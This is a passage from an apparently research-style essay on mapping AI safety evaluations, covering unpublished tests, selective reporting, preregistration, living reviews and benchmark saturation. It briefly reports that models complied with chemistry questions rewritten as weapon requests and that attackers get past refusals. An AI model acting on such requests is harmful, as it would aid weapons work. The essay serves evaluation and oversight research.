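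No one seems to keep a record of the evaluations that researchers considered and abandoned, so we don't know how many are dropped before they are built, even for a single harm.

### What gets published

Developers and researchers often withhold tests of the most dangerous abilities because the questions could help an attacker. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biological tasks, releases two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another biosecurity benchmark, leaves out the prompt for a task about evading screening.

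These decisions limit what an assessor can check, but they needn't leave a cell empty, because a map records that a test exists and both papers make that clear. Tests that outsiders have never heard of are a greater problem. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies now run their own private biosecurity evaluations. Some companies mention theirs. For example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its chemical and biological tests into public ones, private ones for abilities with both good and bad uses, and private ones for high-risk abilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of what developers know from internal evaluations remains undisclosed.

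Unpublished null results are a further concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of this with a hypothetical team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. There don't appear to be any figures on how often this happens with safety evaluations. Hong and colleagues did publish a null main result, but one published trial can't show how many others went unpublished.

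Even the direction of the bias is unclear. An academic who finds that a model helps people make weapons has a more striking paper than one who finds that it doesn't. A developer may prefer to publish the reassuring result. These tendencies could cancel out in one row of a map and not in another, depending on who does most of the testing.

### Which results developers report

Developers can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Testing before measures what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, while testing afterwards measures how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely reported both kinds of result.

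| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear, from one sentence on weapons | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | Briefly |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | No | No |

These models are old, and the table doesn't cover later reports from the same companies. But it shows how a map could count two evaluations of weapons risk that address different questions.

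A small experiment shows why both results matter. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tested four models on questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to make a weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the original questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. The team couldn't test versions without safeguards, so the knowledge scores are only a stand-in for what those versions could do. Even so, a report with only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally risky.

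Testers can also choose among many versions of the same experiment. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. The versions differed in the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could have published only a few of them to support any of these conclusions. This shows how much room there is for selective reporting, but not how common it is.

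Outsiders can rarely check a reported score against anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Different test settings could cause much of this disagreement, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

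### What a search finds

The 98.2% figure may be too high. *Evaluation Cards* draws its results from a shared repository, so if a second organisation published a score that nobody added there, the pairing still appears to have only one source.

Restrictions on sources can affect some harms more than others. In their study of social impacts, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers from their main search for outside evaluations. They also left out reports by government institutes and specialist testers, because those covered subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. Both choices are reasonable for their question, but a map of all safety evaluations with the same rules would lose much of the work on severe risks while keeping most of the academic work on bias.

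Search terms are probably another cause. People who test for toxic language usually use the word "toxicity", but a study of people losing the habit of thinking for themselves might use "autonomy", "dependence", "deskilling" or "automation bias". Nobody appears to have measured whether searches miss more evaluations of hard-to-measure harms than of easily measured ones. A team could check this by estimating the number of missing evaluations separately for each row, though the estimates would be very rough for rows with few entries.

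### The case for lopsided counts

It may be sensible to have more tests for some harms than for others. If toxic replies are common and developers can fix them cheaply, testing for them often is a good use of money. Suppose toxic replies cause 1,000 units of harm a year, and a new test would let developers prevent 10% of it. Another danger causes an expected 10,000 units a year, but a new test for it would help prevent only 0.5%. The test for toxic replies would prevent 100 units of harm a year and the other test only 50, although the other danger is ten times as large.

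This is a good argument for the first few tests of a common harm, but a weaker one for later tests, because developers tend to learn less from each new one. Weidinger and colleagues knew of 83 evaluations of representation harms in 2023, and the last was probably less useful than the first. The interviews also suggest that companies choose tests partly for reasons other than harm. One developer said that evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

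Risks that are hard to measure don't always have low benchmark counts. In Li and colleagues' survey, risks from several agents interacting had the most benchmarks, but all of those benchmarks tested them in a sandbox, the most convenient setting. A map may therefore need finer categories to show this kind of imbalance.

Three comparisons would help to decide how much of the imbalance is sensible.

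If test counts follow need, rows with many reported incidents should have many evaluations. The MIT incident tracker already sorts incidents into subdomains that a map could use as rows. But incident counts depend on what gets recorded as well as what happens. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of controversies involving AI. Its first collection has 346 incidents from 18 months and its second has 1,688 from the next 20, about 4.4 times as many per month. AI use grew over that time, but people may also have put more effort into recording its failures. Incident records also can't show the need for tests of disasters that haven't happened yet.

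**Expert severity ratings** cover future dangers, and Saeri and colleagues have already collected them for MIT's subdomains. If a row has a high severity rating but few incidents and almost no evaluations, the low number of incidents can't justify ignoring it. Difficulty might still explain the gap, so someone who hasn't seen the counts should also rate how hard each risk would be to test.

A team could list every evaluation that recent system cards mention and check what share of them the map contains. If the map contained 90% of the toxicity tests but 40% of the tests for loss of control, part of its imbalance would be due to tests that were unpublished or that the search missed.

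With only about 20 usable rows, a correlation between test counts and incidents would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Comparing two forms of the same harm, such as open and subtle prejudice, would be more informative. If experts judged them about equally common and serious, but the open form had ten times as many tests, the most likely reason would be that it is easier to measure.

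### How to read an empty cell

An empty cell has five possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. The table puts the cheapest checks first.

| Explanation | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoded | Search the rest of the map for evaluations of the same risk. | Correct the coding. |
| Missed | Search again with the terms that specialists in that risk use, and ask them what is missing. | Add the evaluation. |
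| Built but unpublished | Look for mentions in system cards, and ask developers and government institutes whether they have run such a test. | Ask for the results, or for an outside body to confirm them. |
| Not measurable yet | Ask specialists what result would count as evidence of the harm, and run a small pilot. | Fund research on how to measure it. |
| Never built | Accept this only after the other four checks. | Fund an evaluation. |

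The second check would have ruled out the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP*, since published tests existed for all three capabilities. The third check will often fail because a company declines to answer. The map should then mark the cell "unknown" and give the date of the request, so that readers don't take the lack of an answer to mean that no test exists.

Two low scores for social impacts show why the cause of a gap matters. For models from 2025, environmental costs scored 0.2 and working conditions 0.1, so both would look like gaps. Developers used to report environmental costs, so a disclosure rule would probably do more than funding a new way to measure them. Working conditions need both disclosure and new methods, because outsiders don't know how many labellers a company used or in which countries, and interviewees also described the subject as hard to measure.

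Readers also can't infer the size of a risk from an empty cell. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that when red-teaming finds no problem, the risk isn't necessarily low. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the tenth ended in disaster. Nine successes can't rule out a one-in-four chance of disaster per flight, because at those odds a shuttle would survive nine flights about 7.5% of the time. With no tests at all, there is even less reason to be confident that the risk is low.

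### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments sometimes have to make decisions about a risk while its row in the map is nearly empty. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its dangers arrives, so acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The evidence is fairly strong for harms from AI-generated media, but for some future dangers it consists mostly of theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Their report recommends no particular policy.

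Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to act. A government that waits for proof of harm before requiring disclosure may never get that proof, because companies hold much of the information. Other researchers want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The two positions are often compatible. An empty cell can be a good reason to require developers to say whether they have tested for the risk, though it is a poor reason to ban a product.

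Some critics of regulation would reject even that. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants to keep the existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His position would be more persuasive if people could gain that understanding without new rules, but it's hard to see how they could when evaluations are private. However, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could burden small developers and encourage superficial compliance, which is a reason to start with a short yes-or-no declaration.

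### Registering evaluations in advance

Medicine's main remedy for hidden results is registration, in which researchers publicly record, before a study begins, what they will measure and how. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American register that opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries.

Large heart trials became much less likely to find a benefit around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only two of the 25 published later (8%). None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all of the later ones had.

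Registration probably explains part of the drop in successful trials. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, those teams could have presented that outcome as the main one, and about half of the trials would have looked successful, much as before. But other changes around the year 2000 may also have contributed. For example, older trials may have found the easy improvements, leaving less for new drugs to achieve.

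The study is also better evidence about selective reporting than about unpublished trials, because Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials, which researchers nearly always publish. And registration doesn't always have a visible effect. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that, among published trials of new cancer drugs, registered trials were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. It concludes that other measures are needed to get null results reported in full.

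A register of planned AI safety evaluations would help most with publication and search. If an entry had no results a year later, map makers would know that someone had planned the test and could ask what happened. The register would do little to change which evaluations get built, because it wouldn't include tests that nobody planned. To address that, Apollo Research advises funding the development of evaluations directly, not only the running of them.

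Vaccaro wrote a template for experiments on AI agents that would suit many safety evaluations. Researchers using it record the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the rules for excluding replies, the instructions for any automated judge, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts may be perfectly legitimate, but readers should know that the final one was chosen from fifteen.

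Tests with hazardous content can still be registered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends leaving dangerous details out of public reports, giving them to an independent body and publishing a statement from that body. A register could similarly publish the risk, the type of test and the date, and keep the questions in a sealed file. For open-ended red-teaming, the entry would need to be less detailed, giving only the target and the time available.

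AI researchers are currently under little pressure to register anything. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require registration, and that researchers elsewhere recommend it even though it can cause stress and make projects longer.

Cheating is also easier than in medicine, because a drug trial takes years, while a tester can run a benchmark in an hour, see the result and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The methods were tried on 14 existing models, and the full plan was registered on 25 March 2026. It was then applied to six models that came out later, so nobody could have looked at the results in advance.

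That works for outside testers but not for a developer, who has a new model months before anyone else. To prevent a developer from peeking, an outside body, such as a government institute, would have to keep the questions secret, run the test on the finished model itself, and publish the result whatever it was.

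## How can a map be kept up to date?

A register of planned tests helps only if someone is still working on the map a year later. Fredlund and colleagues found that few teams that make maps plan for this. Röttger and colleagues' count for 2024 averages more than one new safety dataset a week, so a map of AI safety evaluations would soon be badly incomplete without regular updates.

### What a living review is

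Medical reviewers deal with this problem through living reviews. Cochrane (2019) defines a living review as a systematic review that is continually updated with relevant new evidence as it becomes available. This is a way of updating a review rather than a separate type of review, so a team can put an ordinary review into "living mode" for a few years and then take it out again. The team commits in the protocol to how often it will search, when it will add what it finds and when it will stop.

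Cochrane sets three conditions for starting a living review, which is updated as new research appears. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must leave the answer uncertain, and new research must be likely to change the answer. A map of AI safety evaluations clearly meets the last two, since many cells are nearly empty and new tests keep appearing. Whether it meets the first is less certain, because regulators and funders could use such a map but none has promised to.

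The team behind a living review searches the main databases and trial registers every month, and other sources, such as conference proceedings, every three to six months. Most of these searches don't lead to a new version. The team can publish one whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions or, if a lot of evidence is arriving, on a fixed schedule such as every four months. Between versions, a short notice gives the date of the last search and the number of new studies not yet added.

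Cochrane wrote these rules for reviews of treatments, so map makers have to decide what would count as changing a map's conclusions. A 23rd benchmark in a cell changes very little, but the first evaluation in a cell changes what a funder would do, so it should appear on the map straight away.

A team should take a review out of living mode when it no longer meets all three conditions, or when the money or staff run out. Cochrane recommends checking this once a year.

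### Cost and abandonment

Ordinary medical reviews go out of date fairly slowly. Cochrane (2022) cites a study of 100 reviews in which the median time until a review needed updating was 5.5 years, though 7% were already out of date when published.

*Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six pilot projects. The teams screened between three and 300 records a month, which took review authors from five minutes to 32 hours. On the Cochrane reviews, search specialists spent another half hour to six hours. Participants were enthusiastic but worried about the continuing workload and the lack of long-term funding, even though five of the six projects had some money for staff. Only one project republished its review during the study, so the figures probably understate the work of keeping a review going for years.

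Many living reviews seem to end without anyone saying so. Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, found 76 of them in a search up to April 2021. The median number of versions was two, partly because many were recent reviews about COVID-19. Of the 19 that had a planned update interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 had published a retirement notice, so a reader couldn't tell whether a team had found nothing new or had stopped looking.

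Some teams also call their reviews "living" without a clear need to. In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues checked 46 living reviews against Cochrane's three conditions. Ten of the 23 Cochrane reviews clearly met all three, and none of the 23 others did. The check relied on what review authors reported, so more reviews may have met the conditions. Clinical guidelines cited only ten of the 46, which suggests that mapmakers should find an organisation that intends to use their map before promising monthly searches.

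### Evaluations age too

Unlike a drug trial, a benchmark can degrade after it is published. Its code can stop working when the software it depends on changes, and its answers can end up in training data. People also find mistakes in published benchmarks, so a map's risk-of-bias ratings need rechecking from time to time.

Solanke's catalogue gives a rough idea of how much maintenance benchmarks receive. It lists 137 of the 195 benchmarks (70%) as having stale code repositories on GitHub, and 96 as having stale datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The paper doesn't define "stale". If it means that nobody has changed the files recently, many of these benchmarks may still work, since a finished list of questions needs no changes. A better check would be to install each benchmark, run a few questions and record when it last worked.

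Some parts of the catalogue are also less current than others. Solanke's formal report on the complexity of each benchmark covers an earlier set of 176, but the catalogue has since grown to 195. A map could easily have the same problem if its makers added evaluations faster than they appraised them.

### How many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. By their index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. They didn't choose the benchmarks for their relevance to safety, so the share among safety benchmarks could be quite different.

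The index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅. It divides the gap by its standard error (SE), a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

If the gap is small compared with the noise, *S* is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an *S* of at least 0.7 high and an *S* of at least 0.9 very high.

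The standard error normally depends on the number of questions, *n*. But a few of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, which would make even tiny gaps look meaningful, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of *n* instead. This choice makes a huge difference. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%:

| Number of questions used in the formula | Standard error | *S* | Band |
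|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (the square root of 1,000) | 8.2 points | 0.79 | High |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.0005 | Very low |

This four-point gap would be statistically significant on an ordinary test, yet the published index would class the benchmark as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, of five possible. The ranking from most to least saturated was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore useful for deciding which benchmarks to check first, but "29 of 60" is not a firm count.

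Akhtar and colleagues also use the best score so far in place of the highest possible one, so the index can't distinguish a test that the leading models have all mastered from one on which they are all stuck at 30%. On a safety benchmark, the first might mean that every leading model refuses to help build a weapon, and the second that the same attack works on all of them. A map should keep both benchmarks and show the scores where the models cluster.

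Age alone would be a poor basis for retiring a benchmark. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Akhtar and colleagues advise makers to decide, while designing a benchmark, when they will revise or retire it.

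### Old results

Results showing that a model can do something stay useful longer than results showing that it can't. If a 2024 model could plan a cyberattack, the leading models of 2026 almost certainly can too, but a 2024 model's failure is very weak evidence about what they can do. Results on refusals can go out of date in either direction, because developers retrain their models and attackers find new ways to get past refusals.

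Evaluations that gave reassuring results about dangerous abilities need rerunning most urgently. A map could show how many evaluations are out of date by giving two numbers in each cell, such as "nine evaluations, two with results for a current model". A funder might then pay to rerun the other seven on a current model, which would usually cost far less than building a tenth evaluation.

### What the MIT repository's history shows

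The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks rather than evaluations, but it has one of the better public records of upkeep in the field. It began with 777 risks from 43 documents, according to Slattery and colleagues. The later versions appear in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025):

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
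| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

*Repository Updates* (2024) set out a plan to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but the team published only two. The March 2026 journal article by Slattery and colleagues, which reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents, matches Version 4. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed the December 2025 update as its latest. This is a better record than many living reviews in medicine have, and it comes from a well-known project at a large university.

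The team kept the work manageable by accepting suggestions through a public form and, from Version 2 onwards, having one person extract and code the risks. It also publishes every inclusion and exclusion. But the published counts have small inconsistencies. The announcement of Version 4 gives the new total of over 1,700 risks at the top, but further down it still says the repository has over 1,600 risks from 65 documents. The approximate additions in the table sum to about 1,870, roughly 150 more than the published total. Rounding might explain this, or the team may have merged or removed some entries.

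Five of the nine documents added to the repository in December 2025 dated from 2023 or 2024, so its growth partly reflects the team catching up with older work. The same would happen on a map of evaluations, and a reader might conclude that researchers had suddenly started testing a risk when the map's makers had only just found the tests. Each entry should show both its publication date and the date it was added to the map.

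Changing the categories creates a similar problem. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* shows that the repository had 23 subdomains in December 2024 and now has 24. If a map gains a row, evaluations that its makers rejected or put elsewhere years ago may belong there, and the row will look emptier than it should unless the makers look for them again. Cochrane warns that when a review's scope expands, the team may have to repeat its searches over the whole period.

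### AI tools for searching and coding

AI could do some of the monthly work. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, reviewed 24 studies that used AI or partly automated tools in living reviews. They report a mean recall (the share of relevant items that a tool finds) of 96%.

That average comes from only nine studies, one of which measured data extraction rather than searching or screening. It weights the studies equally and uses the midpoint where a study reported a range. Most of the tools were older kinds of software, and only a few were large language models, such as GPT-4 Turbo. Today's models may well do better, but these figures can't show by how much.

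Precision, the share of selected items that are relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, someone has to read 500 records to find one that belongs in the review.

The review is also meant to be a living review. Song and colleagues searched up to 2 April 2025 and planned monthly updates for the next 12 months, but the first version came out in 2026, after most of that period had passed.

### What 96% recall means for a nearly empty cell

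A recall of 96% would be excellent for a review that pools 50 trials, because losing two of them would rarely change the average much. In a map, the effect depends on how many evaluations a cell should contain. If a tool misses each one independently 4% of the time, the chances are:

| Evaluations that exist | Cell looks empty | At least one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 8% |
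| 5 | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 56% |

Suppose a map should contain 500 evaluations, and 12 of its 60 cells should have exactly one each. A tool that finds 96% of evaluations would miss about 20 of them, and there would be a 39% chance (1 − 0.96¹²) that at least one of those 12 cells wrongly looked empty.

The real risk is probably higher, because tools tend to miss unusual items. Many of them learn what is relevant from earlier decisions, and an evaluation of a neglected risk may not resemble anything the team has accepted before. If recall were only 75% for the 12 lone evaluations, the tool would miss three of them. Thirteen cells would then look empty, and almost a quarter of those gaps would be false. Overall recall could still be 96% if the tool missed only 17 of the other 488 evaluations.

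A team should therefore test its tool separately on rare items. The team could collect 30 evaluations of neglected risks that it already knows about and check how many the tool selects. If the tool selects all 30, its recall for such items is probably at least 90%, since a tool with lower recall would find them all less than 5% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

It is safest to let the tool add records to the reading list but never remove any, so that its mistakes create extra reading instead of false gaps. A good use for a language model would be to read a new system card in full and list every evaluation it mentions, because those evaluations may not appear in any database.

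### Reporting what the AI did

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a way to report the use of AI in reviews, drawing on 888 papers about automating them. Among papers published since 2023, 38% of those on ready-made software reported no evaluation of it, compared with 9% of those on language models. Of the language-model papers that were wholly positive about their system, 52% still mentioned some way in which it wasn't yet reliable enough for the job.

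The framework has a checklist for every review, covering the system, its task, its inputs and outputs, human oversight and known failures. The second part adds technical detail according to the complexity of the set-up, in five levels from ready-made software to teams of AI agents. The third part calls for stronger testing when the AI's output can change which studies the review includes, or when people check little of its work, so a simple tool that rejects records on its own may need more testing than a complex one that only helps with drafting.

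Zabaleta and Lin also point out that a hosted model can change without any change to the published review. This is a particular problem for a living map, because similar evaluations classified before and after the change may end up in different rows. The team should record the model version for each decision and repeat its test on known items whenever the version changes. The framework covers only reporting, so a team could follow all of it and still have a tool that misses rare evaluations.

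### A workable routine

| Task | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Monthly | Search preprints, databases, new system cards and institute reports. Post the search date and a list of evaluations awaiting checks. |
| New version | Every four months | Publish a dated copy, keep the old ones, and log every change with its reason. |
| Urgent change | At once | Update the map if an evaluation fills an empty cell, or if the team removes the only one in a cell. |
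| Last-tested model | Monthly | Record the newest model with a published result, the date and who ran the test. |
| Rare cells | Before each version | Have two people search again for every cell with two entries or fewer, and check any entry that an AI tool put there. |
| Condition of entries | Yearly | Try to run each evaluation, check whether it still separates models, and look for newly reported faults. |
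| Retirement of entries | As needed | Mark an entry as retired if its makers withdraw it, its answers have leaked, or it no longer runs. Keep it in the data. |
| Rules | Yearly | Review the search terms, the categories and the case for continuing. |

The log should distinguish between new evaluations, old ones the team has only just found, and ones coders have moved between rows. Only new evaluations show that researchers are doing more work on a risk.

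Keeping a map up to date takes roughly 45 hours a month. If a search returns 300 records, the most that any of Millard and colleagues' pilots handled, two people spending a minute on each need ten hours in total. Double coding ten new evaluations, at 15 minutes per coder for each, takes five hours. Appraising them might take 20 hours and coordination another ten. The total is a little over a quarter of a full-time job, and the yearly checks take extra time.

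Volunteers could keep the map up to date for a while, but experience with living reviews suggests that they would eventually stop. The map needs a named lead and a deputy, preferably people who don't work for a company whose models the evaluations test. Cochrane asks review teams before they start whether they would hand the review over to others if they could no longer maintain it, and a map's makers should decide this in advance too. Three years of funding, with some set aside for a final version, would be a sensible minimum. If no one takes over, the team should state in the final version when it last searched and why it stopped.

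### Is the field too fast for this?

A map is easier to keep up to date if it lists which evaluations exist and leaves out models' scores. Developers release new models every few months, so the scores would be out of date by the end of a review that takes a year. Some AI researchers may object for this reason that a formal review can't keep up, but the objection is weaker for a list of evaluations, which grows by a few entries a week.

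Formal reviews can also be quick. Ulurmak and Kurban set a cutoff of 14 June 2026 for records in their main review and released it within weeks, even though they added two databases in July. An extra search on 19 June found 11 more papers, which they listed separately so that the main count kept its stated cutoff. They saved time by postponing independent double screening. A map's maintainers could similarly list a new evaluation as "pending" after one person has seen it and count it only after a second person has checked it.

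Dropping safeguards doesn't guarantee faster updates, either. The MIT repository relies on a single coder and still missed its quarterly schedule, probably because staff had too little time rather than because the rules were too complex.

The objection is strongest for appraisal, which takes nearly half of the estimated hours, and a benchmark may be saturated before anyone has rated it. A team that falls behind could leave the 23rd cyberattack benchmark unrated for a year without much harm, as long as it marks the benchmark as unrated and continues the monthly search.
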